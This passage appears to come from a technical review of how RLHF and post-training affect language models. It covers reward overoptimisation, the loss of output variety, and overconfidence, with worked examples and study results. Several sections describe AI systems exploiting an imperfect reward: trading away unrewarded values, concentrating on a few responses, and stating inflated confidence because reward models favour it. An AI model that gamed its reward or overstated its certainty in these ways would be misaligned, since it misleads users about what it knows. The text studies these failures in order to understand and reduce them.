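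In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, true reward reached 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the best KL penalty. This is weak evidence that chi-squared is better, because the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 across five runs. The chi-squared results were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

The choice of what to penalise mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, slightly lower doses at each step eventually took patients far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the probability of each action did not improve on the base model's true reward of −72.6 (in thousands). A chi-squared penalty on the combinations of patient state and dose that the system reached raised the true reward to −47.6. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they can differ for a model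 that holds long conversations or uses tools.

### Whether the judged responses resemble the new ones

Rare responses also cause trouble because raters have judged few of them. Coverage is how well the judged responses represent those the trained model will produce. Let e be the typical (root-mean-square) error of the learned reward on the judged responses, relative to what raters would choose on average. By the same inequality as before, the average error on the trained model's responses is at most

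e × √(1 + χ²)

where χ² now compares the trained model with the distribution of judged responses.

Suppose e is 0.1 points and one kind of response makes up 0.1% of the judged data. If the trained model gives that response 10% of the time, the average error could reach 0.33 points, and if it does so 90% of the time, 2.8 points. If the response never appeared in the data, the average error has no limit.

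Judging the current model's own responses improves coverage, while more judgements of the same kind only reduce e. A penalty on movement away from the base model protects against poor coverage only if the judged responses resemble the base model's. Huang and colleagues (2024), whom Laidlaw and colleagues cite, also proposed chi-squared as a better-founded penalty than KL for learning from preferences, using a method similar to DPO.

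### When the reward leaves something out

A reward can correctly measure everything it includes and still cause harm through what it omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a platform that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only revenue and engagement quality. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four quantities can sum to at most 100.

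Suppose the platform starts with high diversity and well-being, and that no quantity can fall below zero:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partly optimised | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Fully optimised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the platform gives up a little diversity and well-being for a larger gain in revenue and engagement. Later the losses outweigh the gains, but the exchange still increases the reward, which omits diversity and well-being. As long as either is above its minimum, the system can reduce it further to gain more reward, so full optimisation drives both to the minimum.

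Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that continuing to optimise a reward that omits something people value eventually pushes true utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Some omitted quantity must be able to fall far enough, and moving too far in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually ensure the second condition. The first may fail for a chatbot's answers. Because space is limited, a reward that ignores safety warnings will favour replacing them with other content, but the number of warnings can't fall below zero.

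Leaving something out of the reward is harmless if the system can't affect it, because every gain in reward is then a gain in utility. If the system can affect it, small changes are still harmless when the reward includes the things that matter most at the moment and the system reduces omitted quantities only as much as it needs to in order to raise the reward. People can then update the reward before the losses outweigh the gains. If the system might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in reward, switching it off immediately is the only choice guaranteed to avoid a loss.

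### A geometric rule for stopping

With three possible responses, we can picture every model as a point in a triangle. Each corner is a model that always gives one particular response, and the centre is a model that gives all three equally often. Average reward rises fastest in one direction, and average utility rises fastest in another. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the error in a reward by the angle between these two directions.

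If A, B and C have utilities of 0, 2 and 1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the angle is 60°. From the centre, where average utility is 1, the most direct way to raise the reward is to move probability from A to C. Utility rises to 1.33 by the time A's probability reaches zero. The model is then at an edge of the triangle, and the only way to raise the reward further is to move probability from B to C, which lowers utility back to 1. RLHF follows a curved path instead, and utility peaks at 1.15 near β = 1.

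If a developer knows that the angle between reward and utility is at most θ, the safe rule is to stop when the direction of movement differs from the reward's by more than 90° − θ. Until then, the movement is within 90° of the direction in which utility rises fastest, so utility can't fall. In the example, this limit is 30°. The first stretch follows the reward exactly, but the edge deviates from it by 60°, so the rule stops the model at the peak.

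Across 30,400 tests in small simulated environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3%. None of the tests involved a language model. The rule would be hard to apply to one, because nobody knows the angle and because the angle weights every possible response equally, however rarely the base model writes it. In the earlier example with the polished fabrication, the angle is 147°, so the rule would forbid any optimisation, although a little helps.

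### How much information a safe reward needs

If limited optimisation is a response to missing information, enough information might make full optimisation safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much an agent would need if it understands its environment and maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. On a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, let s be the lowest average value that counts as safe. Let v be roughly the value that results from maximising a random reward, and let a be the highest average chance that a capable agent can bring about any one particular outcome. The reward must then contain at least this much information about what people want:

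information ≥ (1/a) × KL(coin with chance s ‖ coin with chance v)

With s = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the KL divergence is 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the reward needs at least 2.3 million bits. A rater's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so a developer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. The factor 1/a arises because circumstances may rule out a given good outcome, so the reward must also identify good alternatives for a vast number of other situations.

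The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome does not help predict the value of any other. Reward models generalise, so the real requirement could be far lower. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value and argue that the requirement would still be enormous. Their argument assumes that similar outcomes are possible in the same circumstances, and they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

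Marklund and colleagues' other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under the same objective as RLHF, however little information is available, some reward containing no more than that amount improves on the starting behaviour at some positive optimisation strength. The theorem requires only that the starting behaviour mixes options that look equally good in advance but can differ in practice. It does not provide a way to find the reward or the strength. They also suggest updating the reward as people observe the agent, but have not tested this.

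### Pessimism and its price

A developer can also distrust high scores that rest on little evidence. One method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their lowest score. Suppose three models give a familiar response scores of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an unfamiliar one 0.2, 0.4 and 3.0. The unfamiliar response has the higher average, 1.2 against 1.0, but the familiar one has the higher minimum. An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, so it gives no protection against biases that all the raters share.

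Pessimism can also discard useful information. Wang and colleagues compare two ways to prepare for errors in the reward. The standard method maximises average reward under the worst plausible errors, while theirs minimises regret, the gap in reward between the chosen model and the best model under the same errors.

Suppose three responses have learned rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the absolute errors in these rewards add up to at most 1. For the standard method, the worst error lowers the reward of whichever response the model gives most often. The method therefore ignores the ranking and gives each response a third of the time. Minimising regret still uses all three responses but favours those with higher learned rewards, giving them 53%, 33% and 13% of the time.

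Wang and colleagues tested both methods on a language model, using a stronger reward model to measure true quality. PPO and GRPO are common reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | Highest true reward during training |
|---|---|
| Regret-based method | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Standard worst-case method | 0.79 |

The standard worst-case method did worse than both ordinary algorithms. The regret-based method did best, but the researchers used the stronger reward model both to define quality and to find each peak.

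## Why outputs become less varied

Feedback can raise the average quality of a model's responses while making them more alike. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) opens with a chatbot that tells the same coffee joke all five times it is asked for one. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model concentrates on a few typical responses even though many others would be acceptable. The covariance rule for average quality does not cover variety, but a similar calculation does, and it separates two causes of the lost variety.

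### The rate at which entropy changes

A standard measure of variety is entropy, the average of −log π(y) over the model's responses. If n responses are equally likely, the entropy is log n nats, so the exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of responses.

As β rises, the probability of a response changes at the rate π_β(y) × (r(y) − average r), as derived earlier. Putting this into the definition of entropy gives

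rate of change of entropy = −Cov_β(r, log π_β)

The changes in the logarithms themselves cancel out because the probabilities always sum to one. By the exponential formula, log π_β equals log π₀ + β × r minus a constant, and constants don't affect a covariance. Therefore

rate of change of entropy = −Cov_β(r, log π₀) − β × Var_β(r)

The covariance term depends on whether responses that are already likely under the base model tend to get higher rewards. If they do, optimisation reduces variety from the first step. The variance term is zero at β = 0 and negative when β > 0, as long as the responses to a prompt have different scores, so it reduces variety even if every score is correct.

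Feedback can also increase variety at first. In the earlier two-answer example, the base model gives answer B only 10% of the time, but B scores 2 points higher. Entropy starts at 0.33 nats and peaks at 0.69 near β = 1.1, where the two answers are equally likely. By β = 3, the model nearly always gives B, and entropy has fallen to 0.11.

Suppose a base model tells four jokes equally often, and the learned reward equals their true utilities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Because the jokes are equally likely, the covariance term is zero and only the variance term remains.

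| β | Probability of the best joke | Average true utility | Effective number of jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.85 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 64% | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 95% | 0.99 | 1.2 |

Average utility rises throughout, but someone who wants several different jokes is worse off. A reward that scores one response at a time cannot measure that loss. When all base responses are equally likely, as here, the entropy lost equals the KL divergence from the base model, so a KL limit also limits the loss of variety.

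### Raters' taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters prefer familiar text. They point to psychological research showing that people like what they have met before and find easily processed statements more believable. In their model, the learned reward is

r(y) = U(y) + α × log π₀(y)

where U is true utility, the base model's log-probability stands for familiarity, and α measures the strength of what they call typicality bias. Substituting this into the exponential formula gives a trained model proportional to

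π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × U(y))

(The paper uses β for the reciprocal, so its exponent is 1 + α/β.) If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them. Training then raises their base probabilities to the power 1 + αβ and rescales them. With αβ = 2, the power is 3. Base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing by their sum, 0.16, gives 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The model now gives its most common answer 78% of the time, although the other two are just as good.

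To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. They found α = 0.57 using one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 using another. Each standard deviation of difference in familiarity multiplied the more familiar response's odds of a higher helpfulness rating by more than 1.4. Across four other datasets and five base models, people preferred the more familiar response in 51.6–61.7% of pairs.

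These results show a consistent association, but not necessarily a bias. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one may be both more predictable and more helpful. Human psychology also can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4 labelled one of the four other datasets.

The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the exponent, because they apply to the average log-probability per token and the exponent uses the total. If all responses are 100 tokens long, a weight of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The exponent is then 1.06 at β = 10 and 6.7 at β = 1,000. Typicality bias of this size therefore has a large effect on long responses only under strong optimisation.

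Replacing human raters with language models might strengthen the bias, since those models have also learned to write predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. The version from each training stage wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family. Training made the stories more predictable, but no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the study can't rule out growth of about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

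### An objective that asks for collapse

Removing the bias would not remove the variance term. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual objective strongly concentrates probability even when the reward and training are perfect. In the exponential formula, the base model's probability ratio for two responses is multiplied by exp(β × the difference in their rewards). The paper describes a KL penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to β = 1,000. At that setting, if two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as likely. A trivial difference in quality, or a small error in the reward, can therefore practically eliminate a good response.

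If two outputs earn exactly the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays at its base value whatever β is. This is usual in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns 1 point. A rare correct method therefore remains less likely than a common one, even if the KL penalty is weakened.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. With the ordinary objective, all but one run ended up producing a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model had favoured. The formula does not fully explain this, since the exact optimum would have kept the base model's ratio between the two numbers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this happens because ordinary training gives a stronger learning signal to outcomes the model already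 produces often, so a small lead can grow even when the alternatives are equally good.

### Which stage of training narrows a model

The entropy formula describes optimisation against a reward, but a model may have lost much of its variety before that begins. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) describes an early study by Kirk and colleagues (2023) that compared RLHF with SFT. The study found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries, both among responses to one prompt and across prompts, but found no meaningful difference in instruction following.

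Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked several versions of the open model OLMo 3, all trained from the same pretrained model, through each later stage of training. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the sentences. The table shows how many percentage points each stage added or removed, with the pretrained model's variety set at 100%.

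| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety during SFT, when it learned from reasoning written by just two other models. Instruct started from Think's SFT version and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored about 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of the remaining variety. Reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's variety but reduced Instruct's. On school mathematics problems, Instruct's reduction equaled 37% of the pretrained model's variety.

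In this experiment, language models produced or judged the DPO pairs, and the reinforcement learning used automatic checks, so none of the preference pairs or rewards came directly from human raters. The experiment shows that a model can lose variety without any new human feedback, but it does not measure the effect of raters' tastes. As with sycophancy, human feedback may still contribute indirectly, through models such as GPT-4 that wrote some of Instruct's examples.

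In other models, variety falls at different stages. When Zhang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 for poems, their measure of variety fell from 45.4% in the pretrained model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how predictable stories were to a model from another family, and found that nearly all the change came at SFT. Compared with the pretrained model's stories, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after SFT and 24.0% less surprising after DPO.

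Whether outputs appear less varied also depends on how variety is measured. On creative writing, Think used more varied wording than the pretrained model but told more similar stories. Karouzos and colleagues' score for varied wording rose from 0.23 in the pretrained model to 0.80 in Think, while their score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Entropy over exact responses can miss this kind of collapse because it counts two wordings of the same plot as different.

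### Why supervised fine-tuning can narrow or widen

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to match its examples, including how much they vary. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), models that fitted their fine-tuning data more closely wrote less varied stories, and training on more examples reduced variety further. Larger pretrained models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but the trend reversed among the publicly released instruction-following versions. Many of those versions had also been through preference training, so the reversal cannot be attributed to SFT alone.

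Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on more examples instead brought the variety of models' outputs closer to the human level. They fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two people's answers, for three of the four models. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models' solutions were at first more varied than people's and others' were less varied, and fine-tuning moved both towards the human level.

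The two findings are compatible, because Springer and colleagues' examples were less varied than the pretraining text, while the surveys contained the full range of human answers. Skobelev and colleagues prove that if p is the distribution of the examples' source and q is the model's, then

|chance of a match under p − chance of a match under q| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

A KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows a difference of at most 10 percentage points. A model that learns its examples well must reproduce their variety, whether wide or narrow.

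### Models that can describe variety but not produce it

A trained model may still contain information about answers it no longer gives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. They also asked it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave the correct proportions.

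That last result is weak evidence of knowledge, because the prompt had already stated the proportions. A test with real surveys is more informative. The researchers took 100 questions from American opinion surveys and measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. They described 100 people to GPT-4o, one at a time, and asked it to answer as each. The combined answers had an error of 0.46. When they instead asked once for the whole population's distribution, without describing individuals, the error was 0.22. They also asked the same question 50 times for the same imagined person, and in 57% of cases GPT-4o gave the same answer all 50 times.

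Post-training amplified a failure that pretrained models already had. On five artificial distributions, pretrained models from three families had average errors of 0.19 to 0.20, and their instruction-following versions had errors of 0.34 to 0.54. One of these versions, from Mistral, had an error of 0.45 after SFT and, according to its public description, no RLHF. In OLMo-2, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the pretrained model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training on ordinary text and code caused no such increase in another model, Qwen2.5.

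### When lower variety matters

Losing variety is harmless when the lost responses were wrong. To separate this from the loss of correct responses, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct responses only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss of variety in meaning remained, so most of it came from removing faulty programs. In mathematics, 57–64% of the loss remained, and 83% remained on a test of following detailed instructions, where many different responses can be correct.

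Even when a problem has only one right answer, variety can help a system that samples repeatedly. One common method is to draw several solutions and take a majority vote on the answer, which works best when the solutions make different mistakes. Voting among 16 responses to each school mathematics problem raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, mostly because Think already answered 93% of the questions correctly on a single try. A fairer comparison used two versions that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the one with more varied correct solutions and 7 points for the other.

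In creative work, the loss of variety shows only across many responses. A language model judging one story at a time rated Think and Instruct above the pretrained model in more than 97% of comparisons. But 16 stories by the pretrained model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while 16 by either trained model were equivalent to only about 2.6. The training therefore helps a reader who wants one story, but may hurt a publisher who wants a collection or a large group of writers who all use the same model. RL-Zero's stories were nearly as varied as the pretrained model's, but no better.

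Variety matters even more in simulated surveys, because the result is the distribution of answers. A model that always gives each imagined person's most likely answer will exaggerate agreement within groups, even if each answer is plausible. It can also hide minority opinions that were already less likely to influence the reward because raters disagreed.

Repetition also makes generated training data less useful. Zhang and colleagues had two chatbots each write 1,000 mathematics problems and trained smaller models on the solutions. The smaller models' average accuracy fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the chatbots wrote the problems one at a time, but rose to 36.1% when the chatbots wrote them in batches of five with a probability attached to each problem.

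### Restoring variety by changing the prompt

In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks for several responses and the probability of each, such as five jokes instead of one. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the most typical response to this one is a varied set. They prove that such a request can recover the base model's distribution exactly, but the proof assumes that the model can state the right probabilities.

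The method raised variety in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct requests. With Tülu 3 after DPO, it retained 66.8% of the pretrained model's variety, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One response per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
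| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list gave almost all of the benefit. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US state, direct requests covered 10% of the answers, plain lists 64%, and lists with probabilities 67%. Both kinds of list lowered the share of correct responses from 100% to 96%. They also lowered the quality of creative writing somewhat, mainly in smaller models.

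Later tests cast more doubt on whether the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the correct ones, and a version with probabilities covered 87.2%. With a smaller Llama model, the plain request covered 92.4% and the version with probabilities covered 93.8%. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, also found that plain lists often beat Verbalized Sampling on newer models, perhaps because they tuned the length of the lists and drew many more responses.

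Geng and colleagues' own method uses a random number generator, rather than the model, to make the random choices. For a story, the model first names decisions to make, such as the setting and the main character. It then lists options for one decision at a time. The generator picks one, and the model takes that choice into account when it lists options for the next decision. Once all the choices are made, the model writes the story. The researchers counted only responses with at least 95% of the average quality of ordinary ones. With 256 responses per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, the method gave 7.1 times the variety of direct requests on open-ended chat. About 55 of its responses were as varied as 256 from plain lists. But each response requires several rounds of planning, so the method reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of responses needed.

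Asking the model to describe the population gives more accurate survey results than simulating individuals, but some studies need an answer from each simulated person. Jang and colleagues randomly varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the personal description. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra calls to the model. On a subset of 20 questions, it reduced the error by 0.112. Raising the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes the model's word choices more random, reduced the error by only 0.015.

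### Restoring variety by changing the model

Developers can also change the model itself. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that puts some of the pretrained model's layers back into the trained one. On questions with many correct answers, the method increased variety in three families of models while keeping precision high. It also worked in combination with Verbalized Sampling.

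To preserve variety, Springer and colleagues attach short notes on topic, genre and other features to each document during pretraining, so the model learns a wide range of possible notes. During SFT, the model learns to write a good response that fits a given note, but not which notes to choose. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes a note and then a story to match. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this method closed about 85% of the gap in variety between ordinary SFT and the pretrained model. Its main drawback is that developers must add the notes during pretraining, so they can't apply it to an existing model.

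GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. They choose a quality threshold and the most probable response z above it. Every response y above the threshold then receives the reward

r(z) + (1/β) × [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

The bonus for rare responses exactly offsets their lower base probability, so at the optimum all responses above the threshold are equally likely. The threshold therefore sets the trade-off between quality and variety, because an excellent response is no longer more likely than one that barely passes.

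In a test on creative requests, researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and scored it with a reward model not used in training. They ran their method with the usual KL penalty, which measures divergence over the trained model's outputs, and with a reversed form, which measures it over the base model's outputs. RLOO and GRPO are both ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Method | Quality score | Distinct kinds of response | Variety of meaning |
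|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| Changed reward, usual KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| Changed reward, reversed KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The changed reward produced higher quality scores and more distinct kinds of response, although the standard error on the number of kinds was about 0.25. With every method, responses still varied less in meaning than they did before training.

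## Why confidence stops matching accuracy

Training that concentrates a model on fewer answers also changes how confident it is in them. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Feedback can affect a model's implied confidence and its stated confidence differently. Implied confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer, which researchers read from its output or estimate by asking the same question many times. Stated confidence is the level written in the model's reply, such as "90%" or "almost certain".

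To measure calibration, researchers usually sort answers into ten bins by confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 60% are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Confidence can be uninformative even when this error is low. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has an error of zero. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

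### Why answer probabilities become too high

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a certain kind of question, and that answer is right 70% of the time. The learned reward for the top answer is 1 point higher than for the alternatives. At β = 2, training multiplies the answer's odds by exp(2), from 2.33 to 17.2, which raises its probability to 0.945. The answer is still right only 70% of the time, so the calibration error on these questions rises from zero to 0.245.

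The reward in this example is biased towards the favourite, but an accurate reward has a similar effect. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On questions that the model can't tell apart, the favourite earns 0.7 on average and the other answer 0.3. That gap of 0.4 raises the favourite's probability from 0.7 to 0.84 at β = 2 and to 0.99 at β = 10, because the average reward is highest when the model always gives the favourite.

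The best-known evidence of this change is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that compare GPT-4's answer probabilities with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a model can become more accurate even as its calibration worsens.

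The plots show the combined effect of all post-training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) isolates the preference step by comparing three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the pretrained one, one with SFT, and one with SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. Pretraining and SFT both penalise a model more when it gave less probability to the text that followed. This favours probabilities that match real frequencies, which DPO's loss does not do.

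### What a change of temperature can repair

Developers can lower a model's answer probabilities without retraining it. Setting the sampling temperature to T divides the logarithm of the odds between any two answers by T, so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* on Anthropic's early RLHF models, which had seemed very poorly calibrated. A temperature of 2.5 largely fixed their calibration on three tests. In the example above, the same temperature would lower the inflated probability from 0.945 to 0.76.

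How well this works depends on how the reward distorted the probabilities. If raters favour familiar text, training raises the base probabilities to a power, and a temperature equal to that power undoes the change exactly. But if the reward adds 1 point to every favourite, no single temperature works for all questions. A temperature of 3.36 returns the example's favourite to 0.7. A favourite that started at 0.5 would rise to 0.88, and the same temperature would lower it only to 0.64.

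Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature change can't fix. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addressed uneven distortion by predicting a separate temperature for each token. On three tests, this improved RLHF models' calibration by roughly 10–50% compared with earlier methods.

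A higher temperature doesn't make a model's wording more cautious. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still used emphatic phrases more often than hedges at the maximum temperature. A public reward model tested in the study gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. People relied on plain statements almost as often as emphatic ones (86% and 89% of the time), but on hedged ones only 10% of the time. A reward that favours plain statements over hedges therefore trains a model to sound certain, even if the model never uses a word like "definitely".

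### Stated confidence can be the better guide

In 2023, stated confidence looked like a way around the damage to answer probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared the two in five chatbots, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They estimated answer probabilities from ten samples per question. They also asked each model to state the probability that its answer was correct, either for a single guess or for each of several guesses. GPT-4's calibration errors were as follows:

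| Source of confidence | General trivia | Science exams | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Considering several answers helped GPT-4 most on the two harder tests. Stated confidence was not always better than answer probabilities, since Claude 1's stated confidence did worse on the same two tests when it made only one guess. Tian and colleagues measured stated confidence only after RLHF, so their results don't show whether RLHF had made it worse.

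### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the models they tested stated a wide range of confidence scores after supervised fine-tuning, but mostly very high ones after preference training with PPO or DPO.

To find out why, they took pairs of better and worse responses from a public test set and added a confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. Reward models consistently preferred a response with a high score to the same response with a low score, even when it was the worse of its original pair. The models also chose the worse response much more often when it had a high score and the better one had a low score than when neither had a score. The bias was weaker when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence score. Raters' preference for a confident tone may contribute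 to the bias, but the experiment did not test its cause.

Leng and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first trains the reward model further on responses with added scores, so that it prefers high confidence on the better response of a pair and low confidence on the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s (from 0 to 1) from the response, obtains a reward r for what remains, and compares r with a running average m of recent rewards. The model then receives

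r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

If the average is 1, a response worth 2 earns 3 with full confidence, and a response worth 0 earns −1. With no confidence, both earn 1.

The table shows results for a model with 8 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first. The second column gives its average calibration error over six tests.

| Training | Average error | Error on CommonsenseQA | Accuracy on CommonsenseQA |
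|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.43 | 0.21 | 72% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.17 | 76% |
| Ordinary PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.46 | 0.22 | 77% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.37 | 0.12 | 77% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.33 | 0.05 | 77% |

Compared with ordinary PPO, the retrained reward model cut the average error by 9% and the adjusted reward cut it by 19%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the reductions were 30% and 74%.

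Ordinary PPO did not worsen this model's calibration overall, and calibration error fell on four of the six tests. But the training prompts included no requests for a confidence score, so there were none for the reward model to favour. When some prompts did include such requests, the average error rose above that of SFT. The error of 0.22 on CommonsenseQA is about what a model with 77% accuracy would get by stating full confidence every time. This is the clearest evidence in the experiment that the reward model's bias passes into the trained model.

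The adjusted reward mainly lowered confidence overall. Its AUC on CommonsenseQA was 0.58, compared with 0.59 for SFT, so stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were right. The formula helps explain this because the reward for any given response is linear in s. The model therefore earns the most by stating full confidence if it expects an above-average reward and no confidence otherwise, and never by stating a value in between, such as 70%.

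### Measurements on newer models

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured both kinds of confidence in six open models on MMLU questions, before and after post-training. To measure stated confidence, they showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked for the percentage chance that the option was correct.

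| Model (parameters) | Accuracy | Error of answer probabilities | Error of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 | 0.35 → 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.41 |
| Qwen3 (4 billion) | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 | 0.45 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.40 → 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.71 |
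| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.68 |

All six models became more accurate but less well calibrated on both measures. These figures cover all of post-training, so they don't show how much of the loss of calibration came from preference judgements. None of the models was a leading commercial one.

Stated confidence did much worse here than in Tian and colleagues' tests, partly because they asked only about the model's own best guesses, while this test covered all four options. Three of the four are wrong, so a model that states 90% for every option has an error of 0.65. The test therefore measures how readily a model endorses any answer it is shown.

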